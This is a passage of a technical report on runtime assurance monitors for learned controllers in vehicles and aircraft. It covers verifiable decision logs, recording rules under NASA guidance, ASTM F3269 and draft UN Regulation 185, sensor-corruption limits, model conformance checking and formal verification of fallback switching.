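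A later abstract from Stuttgart, *SNARKs for Control System Safety and Security*, describes a way to avoid the most computationally demanding equations. It changes the proof system itself so that proofs cover authenticated inputs and the memory carried between periods, which removes the need to translate signatures and hash functions into a circuit. Proof generation was 89 times faster than the baseline. Verification took 70% less time for computations on authenticated data and 33% less for those with memory. The test case was a quadcopter's flight controller, and the abstract concludes that the method is feasible for "simple control systems with moderate timing requirements".

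These figures are relative, and the 10 Hz from 2023 shouldn't be multiplied by 89 because the baseline may be a different program. The talk on circuit design reports a circuit resembling the A320's normal flight control law, with fixed gains. This is closer to a real aircraft than a filter is, but it is still a controller, like the other examples, and none of the three sources includes a proof of a monitor's reachability check.

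### Reachability checks at control rates

A formula like the braking check could probably run with a proof at 10 Hz now, since it is no more complicated than the laboratory controllers. A full reachability computation would need a much larger circuit. Multiplying two intervals takes four products and several comparisons, or more than 100 equations. With 50 such multiplications in each of 100 time steps, the circuit would have over half a million equations, not counting those for testing obstacles. By this rough estimate, proving a full check at control rates looks unrealistic for now.

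The monitor could avoid most of this work by proving only that it holds a valid certificate. It would search for $\Gamma$ and $\beta$ with ordinary software, and the circuit would check the two equations and the row sums. If $G_2$ is fixed, multiplying by it adds almost no equations to the circuit. For the system with 1,860 numbers, the comparisons would take roughly 120,000 circuit equations, and computing set 1 would add few more if the model is linear. None of the sources here has tried this combination.

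An audit can use proofs generated after the decisions were made. The vehicle can record a hash of the inputs immediately, and its operator can generate proofs overnight, or only for disputed decisions. Each proof then has to show that the hidden inputs match the hash and lead to the recorded decision. Only an actuator that verifies each command before acting on it needs proofs at control rates.

The main reason to use zero-knowledge proofs here is secrecy. An operator may not want to reveal where its vehicles drive, and a manufacturer may regard its recoverable set as a trade secret. The Stuttgart demonstrator of 2023 omitted the random values that make a Groth16 proof hide its inputs, because none of its data was confidential. An audit version would have to restore them. Zero-knowledge model checking applies the same idea to a whole design. The manufacturer would prove that a secret program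 satisfies a published specification in every state it can reach, and the auditor would see only the specification and the proof. That proof would help the auditor check a particular decision only if it referred to the same program hash as the decision record.

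## Recording duties in aviation, road traffic and EU law

An auditor can replay a switching decision only if the system recorded it and the holder of the record must hand it over. Aviation has recommendations specifically for runtime assurance, but they are voluntary and do not define what the record should contain. Road traffic will probably soon have more detailed rules, mainly about whether a person or the automated system was driving.

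### Aviation

*Runtime Assurance of Aeronautical Products*, a NASA report (Brat and Pai, 2023), recommends that a system record all monitoring data relevant to analysis after a flight, so that engineers can spot early signs of incidents, investigate the incidents that happen, and diagnose failures. The recommendation uses the word "shall" but is not binding. The report's recommendations are preliminary and are meant for the US aviation regulator and industry standards committees.

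Developers can decide which data are relevant, so a developer might log only takeovers. That would defeat the first purpose, because a shrinking safety margin in accepted actions from one flight to the next is an early sign of trouble, and it shows up only in the records of those actions. The report sets no retention period and no rules on who may read the data. It lists "security integrity", the absence of improper alterations, among the properties a trustworthy system may need. That property applies to the runtime assurance system itself, so a regulator would have to extend it explicitly to the log.

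Brat and Pai don't ask for the reason for a switch either, but another of their recommendations makes it important to record. They distinguish legitimate violations of the monitored limits, which should trigger the fallback, from false alarms and missed detections, which should trigger a self-test. An investigator who knows only that the monitor responded can't tell whether the aircraft was in danger or the monitor was faulty.

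Two of their development rules would also help an auditor. Engineers should specify every variable the monitor observes, which provides an initial list of fields to record. They should also be able to trace each system requirement to the monitor's code and back. An auditor who has identified the program by its hash could then find the requirement that a disputed line of code implements.

The industry standard for the same architecture is ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269-21), published in 2021 and written with drones in mind. Developers comply by deriving requirements from the standard and adding them to the specification of the larger system. The standard's table of contents has sections on the monitor, the switch, the recovery function and the timing of events, but none on recording. A customer or an aviation authority could add a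 recording requirement to the same specification, and engineers would then have to verify it like any other.

ASTM gives developers two freedoms that make good records more important. Developers can upgrade the complex function after certification with few changes to the approval, so one approved drone might fly with several neural networks in a year. They can also use components whose source code is unavailable, and an auditor may be unable to rerun those components.

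The standard advocates runtime assurance for functions that have not gone through the traditional assurance process, while Brat and Pai would keep that process in place. Their more cautious position seems right for neural networks until there is more evidence of how runtime monitors perform in service. Decision records could supply that evidence.

### A UN regulation awaiting adoption

In June 2026 the UN's forum for vehicle standards voted for rules on fully automated driving, but the vote did not bring them into force. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) calls them the first global regulations of this kind and says the forum "adopted" them. However, according to the United Nations (2026), which notified governments on 30 July, draft Regulation 185 counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of the parties to the underlying agreement object within six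 months.

That period ends on 30 January 2027. If too few countries object to block the regulation, it enters into force on the day of its adoption. It will not apply in countries that have objected or given notice that they do not intend to apply it from that date.

The draft relies more on the manufacturer's safety management, safety case and in-service monitoring than on fixed tests, according to *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* from GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations. This makes records more important than they would be under a pass-or-fail test. A manufacturer may claim in its safety case that the fallback can always stop the vehicle in time, but only data from actual driving can show whether this remains true as brakes wear and software changes.

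According to GlobalAutoRegs' *EDR/DSSAD informal group status report to GRVA*, the draft's recording rules are in Annex 8. They require a data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD). The text kept changing until shortly before the vote. In May, experts noticed that the draft lacked content they had already agreed on, and the final amendments in June changed the fallback requirements and the specifications for recorded data. Anyone designing a log should therefore use the June version.

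### Driver changes and controller changes

According to GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD guidance document*, the storage system has to record certain events and their times, including switching automated driving on or off, leaving the conditions for which the manufacturer designed the driving system, and fallback responses. It also records continuous vehicle motion and sensor data around a trigger such as a collision.

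*Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*, by the British transport research company TRL, explains that these data help determine whether the system or a human driver was responsible at the time of an incident. They also show whether the system followed the correct procedure when something went wrong.

In the braking example, the learned controller and the fallback are both parts of the automated system. When the monitor switches from one to the other at 25.5 m, automated driving stays on and no human takes over, so a record of activations would not show the switch.

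The takeover might still count as a fallback response, but "fallback" has a different meaning in traffic regulation. TRL's example is a fallback to a "Minimal Risk Condition", such as a safe stop. A latched monitor that brakes the vehicle to a standstill would probably qualify, but an unlatched one that brakes for 1.3 seconds and then returns control, as in the first version of the example, probably would not. A manufacturer could therefore comply with the event list without recording most switching decisions.

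Even an entry for a fallback response would not explain the response, because the list of events doesn't require the reason or the calculation behind it. The system also has to record the activation, overriding and deactivation of a feature, but a summary of open issues on GlobalAutoRegs includes the need to clarify what these terms mean.

The data around a collision come closer to a decision record. In February 2026, the working group on data storage approved definitions for detected objects, according to GlobalAutoRegs, so the record should show some of what the vehicle perceived. The EU, Germany, the Netherlands and the UK had also submitted a proposal on data precision. Precise data make replay more reliable, but without a record of the proposed action and the error bounds, an auditor would still have to guess what the monitor was checking.

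### Collisions, near misses and short recordings

A correction from April 2026, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), makes camera images mandatory from 7 seconds before a trigger to 7 seconds after it. If a defective monitor accepted the proposal at 25.5 m, the vehicle would hit the obstacle within about two seconds, so the images would cover the decision. They could also help an investigator check whether the measured distance was accurate.

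Seven seconds is too short for some other failures. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the UK's transport department gave the working group data from a US crash investigation in which the car alerted its driver in three stages. The first alert lasted 5 seconds and the second 8. If the collision came after the third alert began, the first ended at least 8 seconds before impact, so the images would not have shown it and investigators would have had to rely on time-stamped events.

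If the fallback works, there may be no detailed recording. After the refusal at 25.5 m, the vehicle stops in time, so no collision triggers a recording. The working group left near misses to a second phase, and in March it still wanted to clarify the concept of a near miss and what recording near misses would contribute to safety. TRL, by contrast, lists near misses and emergency maneuvers among the events a good dataset should explain.

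Regulators could base the definition of a near miss on the margin that a runtime monitor already calculates in every period, for instance by counting every negative margin. But manufacturers choose their own error bounds, and slightly tighter bounds would turn the negative margin at 25.5 m into a positive one. The same moment would count as a near miss for one manufacturer and not for another, and the more cautious manufacturer would appear to have the worse record. A usable definition would have to fix the error bounds or require the raw measurements.

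Regulators and industry have had a similar dispute over the sampling rate of event data recorders, which store data from around the time of a crash in ordinary cars. The working group chose 10 samples a second over 2 for the next version of the recorder rules. Industry objected to the burden, while regulators wanted the data to reconstruct accidents.

At 15 m/s, a vehicle travels 7.5 m between samples at 2 samples a second and 1.5 m at 10 samples a second. In the braking example, a takeover one control period late can cause a collision. At the lower rate, an investigator could detect that delay only by reconstructing the start of braking from later speeds. The regulators have the stronger position here, since ten records a second take up little storage.

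### Protection and access

The guidance for the new UN rules covers the format, accessibility and security of the stored data. However, the published summaries mention no outside witnesses or anchors, so a manufacturer who controls the storage could change the data unnoticed.

In February the working group had also still not agreed on whether storage must resist fire. The rules allow storage outside the vehicle, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, a summary of draft guidance. An outside copy would survive a vehicle fire, but the manufacturer might hold it, so the vehicle should send its tree heads to someone else.

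The same draft guidance requires a standard electronic interface for retrieving the data. If the vehicle has controls for manual driving, its display must also show when someone activated or deactivated automated driving. Access to the exact times is subject to data protection rules, although after a crash they may be the most important data for a driver who denies having been in control.

A standard interface defines how to read the data but does not determine who has the right to demand them. For a verifiable log, the interface would also have to deliver the original bytes and the inclusion proofs.

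Privacy can limit what event data recorders are required to record. The UN regulation on them, published on EUR-Lex, excludes from its scope the vehicle's identification number, its location, information about the driver, and the date and time of the event. Investigators therefore can't rely on the required data to identify the car or the time of the event. The method described earlier for hashing personal data could link a record to its vehicle without revealing the identification number, though this is an inference and not part of the regulation.

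The regulation also does not require a value to be recorded if the vehicle has no sensor for it or the sensor was not working at the time. This exemption is reasonable for a crash recorder, but in a decision log it would permit missing entries just when a sensor had failed.

### How the UN rules reach EU law

In the EU, a vehicle's recording duties depend partly on how automated it is. The European Commission has type-approval rules for fully automated vehicles. For other automated vehicles, a recital to those rules refers to UN Regulation 157 on automated lane keeping, which the EU intended to add to its list of compulsory UN regulations. (A recital explains the purpose of a law and does not itself create a duty.)

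The manufacturer of a driverless delivery van therefore has to start from different rules than the manufacturer of a car that keeps its lane on a motorway, even if both use the same monitor. Regulation 185 would presumably need its own entry on the EU's list, in addition to its adoption in January 2027, to become compulsory in the EU. Both sets of rules concern the approval of road vehicles and would not cover a drone or a factory robot with the same kind of monitor.

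### When the manufacturer holds the evidence

A regulator with a right to the data may still depend on the manufacturer to find the relevant part. *Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance* (Perren, Balcombe and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a monitoring system it proposed for the UK government. The system was designed for driverless shuttles and delivery vehicles that travel at up to 20 mph. At the time, developers already collected data from their vehicles but did not have to share it.

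Under the proposal, the manufacturer identifies and investigates unsafe events and immediately reports severe ones, such as collisions with injuries. Other data reach the regulator in periodic reports. Perren and colleagues also cite a recommendation by the Law Commissions, the UK's law reform bodies, to give the regulator powers to collect data from the companies responsible for the vehicles. They suggest that a manufacturer or operator may face criminal prosecution if it misleads the regulator by misrepresenting or withholding data.

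Prosecutors would have to prove that the withheld data existed. A countersigned tree head would make this much easier, because the manufacturer could no longer claim that the vehicle never wrote the missing records.

Event reports can also miss a defect that nobody is trying to hide. Suppose every monitor in a fleet wrongly uses the point estimate instead of the worst case. At 15 m/s, they accept the proposed acceleration at distances between 24.6 m and 25.7 m, where the correct rule calls the fallback. The vehicle covers 1.5 m per control period, so a complete log would record one wrong acceptance in about three of every four approaches. Most of these acceptances cause no accident, because the true state is rarely the worst case. The periodic reports would show only that the fleet has fewer takeovers than expected.

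A regulator with access to the complete log could find the defect by replaying randomly chosen records with an independent program. If a fraction $f$ of the records is wrong, a sample of $n$ records contains at least one of them with probability

$$P=1-(1-f)^n$$

With ten such approaches per hour of driving, about one record in 4,800 is wrong. To have a 95% chance of finding a wrong record, the regulator would need a sample of about 14,400, the number a vehicle writes in 24 minutes. The manufacturer must commit to the tree head before the regulator chooses the records, because otherwise the manufacturer could correct the chosen records first. This method needs a log of every period, not only of events.

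### The recording rules compared

The table compares the rules against the fields and protections that a verifiable decision record needs. ASTM's standard has no column because it has no section on recording. The entries for Regulation 185 are based on the published summaries, and its annex sets out the individual data elements in more detail.

| Field or property | NASA recommendations | Draft UN Regulation 185 and guidance | UN rules on event data recorders |
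|---|---|---|---|
| Legal status | voluntary | adoption possible on 30 January 2027 | condition of vehicle approval |
| Periods recorded | developer decides | listed events, and the time around a trigger | the time around an event |
| Clock time | developer decides | yes, for listed events | outside the scope |
| Measured values | those relevant to later analysis | vehicle motion and sensor data around a trigger | where the vehicle has a working sensor |
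| Controller in charge | developer decides | automated driving on or off | driver-assistance status under discussion |
| Proposed action and margin | developer decides | not listed | not listed |
| Reason for a switch | not required, but needed for diagnosis | type of event only | not listed |
| Protection of the data | none specified for the log | security requirements | national and regional privacy law still applies |
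| Outside witnesses | none | not listed | not listed |
| Access | not specified | standard interface, some data on the vehicle's display | subject to national and regional privacy law |

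## What an intact log cannot show

A vehicle can hit an obstacle even if its log is complete, every signature is valid and every decision replays correctly. The safety proof depends on assumptions that the log contains but cannot confirm. The true state must be among those the monitor considered, the model must match the vehicle, and the recoverable set must exclude every state that leads to harm. The monitor must also apply the right rule, and the fallback must work as well on the road as it did during verification.

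### Signed readings that mislead

Suppose a parking bump misaligns the vehicle's radar so that it adds 4 m to every distance. The radar signs each reading with its own key, so the false readings still carry authentic signatures. At a true distance of 21.5 m and a speed of 15 m/s, the radar signs a reading of 25.5 m. The monitor switches to the fallback, which is the correct decision for 25.5 m, but the vehicle hits the obstacle at about 3.2 m/s.

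Comparing successive readings doesn't reveal a constant error, because the error doesn't change the differences between the readings. A second distance sensor would reveal it, and so would the final reading, which is 4 m even though the vehicle is touching the obstacle.

*Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack*, by Yasser Al-Eryani, describes a case in which true readings mislead. In a mobile phone network, a learned program shifts load between radio cells, partly based on what phones report. Someone who owns many phones can deliberately create the conditions that the phones accurately report. Every cryptographic check passes because nobody forged anything. The monitor still receives the true state and can react to it, but the log doesn't show that somebody caused the overload on purpose.

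### How many corrupted sensors a monitor can tolerate

Al-Eryani's main theorem concerns a stronger attacker, who can write any values to up to $q$ measurement channels and also influences the learned controller. The monitor calls the fallback only once the state has left a trigger set inside the recoverable set. With no measurement noise and no switching delay, this keeps the system safe exactly when the safety-relevant output can still be determined after the removal of any $2q$ channels. In symbols, the condition is

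$$\mathcal N(A,C_{\setminus\Gamma})\subseteq\ker H\quad\text{for every set }\Gamma\text{ of }2q\text{ channels}$$

$A$ describes how the state evolves, $C_{\setminus\Gamma}$ the measurements that remain, and $H$ the output that matters for safety. $\mathcal N$ contains the differences between states that the remaining measurements can never reveal. The condition requires that these hidden differences have no effect on the output. (Its necessity also depends on the learned controller being able to drive the system into the hidden states.)

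A vehicle with several distance sensors shows why the number is $2q$ and not $q$. When one of three sensors is corrupt ($q = 1$), the other two outvote it, and removing any two sensors still leaves one that measures the distance. With only two sensors, the readings disagree and nobody can tell which is right, and removing both leaves no distance measurement. Adding a speed sensor to the pair doesn't help, because speed alone can't reveal how far away the obstacle is.

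Al-Eryani calculated how many corrupted channels the monitor can tolerate in a simulated ring of six cells with eight channels, six from phones and two from counters inside the base stations. The monitor tolerates one if safety depends on the load of every cell, two if safety depends on the load of only one cell, and three if safety depends only on the total load.

Trusted sensors make a bigger difference. With a third counter, the counters alone determine the whole state, and all six phone channels can be corrupt at once. Location also matters, since two neighboring counters raised the limit to two, while two placed as far apart as possible left it at one. These numbers come from a linear model of one small network in which the attacker always controls the same channels, and Al-Eryani claims only that the mechanisms hold more generally.

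The theorem is about monitors, but it also limits what auditors can learn from a log. If the condition fails, a safe run and an unsafe one can produce identical readings. A log that contains only those readings is then the same for both runs, so an auditor cannot tell them apart by replaying or analyzing it. The auditor needs a source the attacker could not reach, such as a roadside camera or the damage to the vehicle. It would help if each record listed where its readings came from and who could have altered them before they were signed.

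Agreement between several programs may also prove little. Al-Eryani tested a monitor that scores software agents by how well their reports match what the other agents predict. When one agent was wrong, its score fell from 1.00 to 0.02. When the measurements were corrupt, every agent's conclusion was correct for the data it received, and no score fell below 0.48 while the system left the safe set.

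With measurement noise, the condition is still necessary but no longer sufficient. A more cautious monitor can preserve safety by calling the fallback whenever any state compatible with the readings lies outside the trigger set. The braking monitor's worst-case rule is similar, but its error bounds allow only for ordinary measurement error. If they also had to allow for corrupt sensors, so many states might be possible that the fallback never returned control. An attacker who can push the system to the edge of the trigger set can force takeovers in any case, so a log full of correct takeovers may be a sign of an attack.

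An auditor who calculates the limit from a model fitted to data should also check how close the system is to violating the condition. In one test, a model error of about 0.14% raised the calculated limit from one channel to three, although the real system still tolerated only one.

### Brakes that are weaker than the model

If the vehicle's brakes have worn and deliver 4.5 m/s² instead of 5, the record of the refusal at 25.5 m is still identical, because the monitor calculates with the modeled 5 m/s². In the worst case, the fallback has 25.0 m to stop from 15.2 m/s. With the worn brakes it needs 25.7 m instead of 23.1 m, so the reserve of 1.90 m becomes a shortfall of about 0.7 m, and the vehicle hits the obstacle at about 2.5 m/s.

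The monitor made the wrong decision one period earlier, when it let the learned controller continue at 27.0 m. If the network proposed the same acceleration then, a monitor with the true braking strength would have switched to the fallback at any reading below 28.4 m. Braking from 27.0 m would have left 0.83 m to spare even in the worst case. Replay uses the same wrong model, so it confirms the monitor's decision.

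The records after the takeover can reveal the error. Conformance checking computes the reachable set for the logged commands and tests whether the logged measurements lie inside it. A model is reachset-conformant if its reachable set contains everything the real system can do, at every time step and in every situation:

$$\mathcal Y_k(\text{model})\supseteq\mathcal Y_k(\text{vehicle})$$

According to *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (2024), reachset conformance is necessary and sufficient for safety results to carry over from the model to the real system. One stop outside the predicted range disproves conformance, but a finite number of samples can't prove it in general.

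A test case needs an initial state, the inputs, the measured outputs and their timestamps, plus the starting mode if the system has several modes (*Efficiently Obtaining Reachset Conformance for the Formal Analysis of Robotic Contact Tasks*, 2024). A log of every control period contains all of these, but a log of switches alone lacks the measurements that follow the takeover.

The table shows the check for a takeover at a measured speed of 15.0 m/s. The first and later readings may each be off by up to 0.2 m/s, so the model's tolerance is 0.4 m/s either way.

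| Time after takeover | Readings the model allows | Speed with worn brakes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 12.1 to 12.9 m/s | 12.75 m/s | consistent |
| 1.0 s | 9.6 to 10.4 m/s | 10.5 m/s | model disproved |
| 2.0 s | 4.6 to 5.4 m/s | 6.0 m/s | model disproved |

Even with the least favorable errors, the readings leave the predicted range after 1.7 s, about halfway through the stop. An unlatched monitor that brakes for only 1.3 s might never collect this evidence. The stop that disproves the model may also end in a collision, so regular tests of full braking on a clear road would be sensible.

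Checking each time step separately can miss errors. Suppose a revised model allows any constant deceleration from 4.5 to 5.5 m/s². Starting from exactly 15 m/s, the speed can be 9.5 to 10.5 m/s after one second and 4 to 6 m/s after two. A log with 10.5 and then 4 m/s passes both checks, although the vehicle would have had to brake at 6.5 m/s² in between. Trace conformance catches this error by requiring that a single run of the model reproduce the whole sequence.

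### How much data a model needs

A real brake's behavior varies even without wear. *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Lützow, Urbano et al., 2026) reports tests of one brake disk and one set of pads under eight conditions. Each test started at the equivalent of 100 km/h and used the same commanded pressure, but the disk had previously been hot, wet or corroded, or was wet during the test. A single deterministic model fitted to six of the tests had a mean squared pressure error nearly eight times that of the worst model fitted to just one test.

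The team then let six terms of the model vary within ranges, and chose the ranges that gave the smallest predicted sets that still enclosed the measurements. These sets also enclosed the measurements from the two tests the team had held back.

The hydraulic unit on this test bench took 0.14 s to respond. At 15.2 m/s, a vehicle travels 2.1 m in that time, more than the entire 1.90 m reserve in the braking example. The example assumes that the brakes act immediately, and nothing in its decision record would contradict that assumption.

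If the team fits $p$ parameters to $n$ tests, the expected probability $\eta$ that the predicted sets also enclose a new test satisfies

$$\mathbb E(\eta)\ge 1-\frac{p}{n+1}$$

With six parameters and six tests, the bound is only 14%. Lützow and colleagues acknowledge that eight tests are too few for a useful guarantee. Raising the bound to 99% with six parameters would take 599 recorded stops.

The expected value is an average over all the data sets one might have collected. *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees* (Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff, 2026) also gives a bound that holds with a stated confidence. For a simulated pendulum with five parameters, 500 runs are enough to guarantee 95% coverage, with less than a one-in-a-million chance of collecting a data set for which coverage falls short. Guaranteeing 98% takes about 1,160 runs.

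These guarantees apply only if new stops resemble the recorded ones, and brake wear makes them differ. If the fallback takes over once an hour, a vehicle needs 599 hours of driving to collect 599 stops, and its brakes will have worn by then. A fleet collects stops faster but mixes data from brakes in different conditions. After a known change, engineers can give the old data less weight, or widen the ranges by judgment until new data arrive. Widening the ranges is a reasonable precaution but provides no statistical guarantee.

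### Hazards outside the safe set

The monitor can apply its rule correctly and still allow harm because the rule leaves something out. Suppose the obstacle is a cart that rolls towards the vehicle at 1 m/s, but the recoverable set was computed for stationary obstacles. The cart would travel 3 m in the 3 s the vehicle needs to stop, so the 1.90 m reserve is too small. Conformance checking could reveal the cart's motion, because the distance falls faster than it would from the vehicle's speed alone, but a hazard that no sensor measures leaves no such evidence.

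Engineers can look for these gaps before the system operates. In a 2022 hazard analysis, Hobbs and colleagues examined a hypothetical flight test in which a neural network steers an aircraft into formation with a piloted lead aircraft. A runtime assurance filter corrects commands that would cause a collision or take the aircraft out of its permitted airspace, and a safety pilot can take over. The analysts asked what would happen if each signal between components were wrong, missing, badly timed, or too long or too short.

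The filter does not protect against the lead aircraft's jet wash, the turbulent air behind its engines. The plan was to train the network to avoid jet wash, with the safety pilot as a backup. Flying through it can cause a loss of control, and the filter's log might show no violation beforehand. The analysis therefore requires the pilot to know what the filter doesn't cover.

The crew may also need to type in a new airspace boundary during the flight. If they make a mistake, the log will correctly show that the aircraft stayed inside the wrong boundary, and only the test range's own map will reveal the error. Position reports from the lead aircraft include a marker for invalid data, but the marker can also be wrong, so the second aircraft has to check whether the reported values are plausible.

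Hobbs and colleagues count the loss of recorded data as a separate hazard and require the aircraft to record everything. But in their list of signals, the recorder receives only position reports and data from the network and the filter. The list omits the command that reached the aircraft's controls and the choice between filter and pilot. An investigator with only the listed signals might have to work out from the aircraft's motion whether the filter or the pilot was in control.

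A hazard analysis can include only the hazards its analysts know about. Near-miss reports and pilots' accounts can add hazards the analysts overlooked, so they are worth collecting even when the log shows no fault.

### What a machine-checked proof adds

Replay exposes a monitor that departs from its program, and an independent second program exposes a programming error. But if both programs implement the same wrong rule, they will agree. *A Formal Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance*, by Slagel, White and colleagues at NASA's Langley Research Center, addresses this problem with a general proof, which they checked with PVS, an interactive theorem prover. Let $S$ be the safety requirement, $M$ the condition under which the learned controller may run, and $G$ a condition from which the fallback can keep the system safe. Engineers must then prove three statements about their own system.

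1. At the start, $S$ holds, and so does $M$ or $G$.
2. While the learned controller runs under the monitor, $S$ continues to hold, and if $M$ fails, $G$ holds.
3. From any state in which $G$ holds, the fallback maintains $S$ for as long as it runs.

In the general proof, these imply that the whole system always satisfies $S$. The learned controller can remain a black box. In the worked example of a vehicle accelerating towards a wall, the proof assumes only that the acceleration is positive and has a known upper limit.

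The monitor in this framework checks $M$ at intervals of at most $\tau$, and the team found the necessary limit on $\tau$ while trying to complete the proof for the vehicle. An auditor can check the logged times against this limit. If two checks were further apart than the limit allows, the proof no longer covers the system, even if both decisions were correct. *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS* (Slagel, White and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up paper, applies the framework to drone operations and derives how often the drones' sensors must take readings.

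Both papers leave aside the difficulties of deployment, and copying a proven rule into a real monitor is one of them. The vehicle example gives the furthest position at which the learned controller may continue as

$$s_\tau=\frac{\left(\sqrt{A(W-D)}-\tau\right)^2}{2}$$

where $A$ is the acceleration limit and $W-D$ the free distance. The formula subtracts a time from a speed, so it presumably assumes units in which $A$ is 1, or contains a misprint. An engineer who inserted 5 m/s² and 20 m would get a $\tau$ of 2 s and a position limit of 32 m, which is beyond the wall. The log would then show a monitor that followed its rule exactly. Deriving the monitor's formula automatically from the proof, as ModelPlex does, avoids such copying errors.

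### Fallbacks that fail in operation

The proof assumes that the fallback works, but engineers often verify a fallback as if it knew the true state. Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, verify a fixed controller $\pi$ that receives only an estimate $x+e$. Instead of the best possible action, they use the controller's actual response under the worst disturbance $d$ and the worst estimation error $e$:

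$$\min_{d,e}\ \nabla V\cdot f(x,\pi(x+e),d)$$

Full braking is insensitive to such errors because it doesn't use the sensors once it has started. A fallback that steers towards gaps may depend on the same faulty camera as the network. Lin and colleagues point out that engineers can always choose error bounds large enough to cover every error in operation, though larger bounds make the result more cautious. To find out how large those errors are, engineers have to compare the logged estimates with independent measurements, such as surveyed positions along a test route.

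The fallback can also be too weak. In another of Al-Eryani's simulations, phones created real additional load in one cell. The network stayed safe with up to 2 extra sessions per period but not with 5. The monitor received the true load throughout and switched correctly, but the fallback could not handle it.

An auditor can find such failures by checking whether the margin shrank after each takeover. The braking vehicle's margin should stay constant under full braking. If the brakes deliver 4.5 m/s², it shrinks by 10 cm for every meter travelled, or 2.5 m over a stop from 15 m/s. Measurement errors can explain at most about 1.6 m of that. Searching a fleet's logs for shrinking margins would therefore find vehicles with weak brakes, including those that stopped in time.
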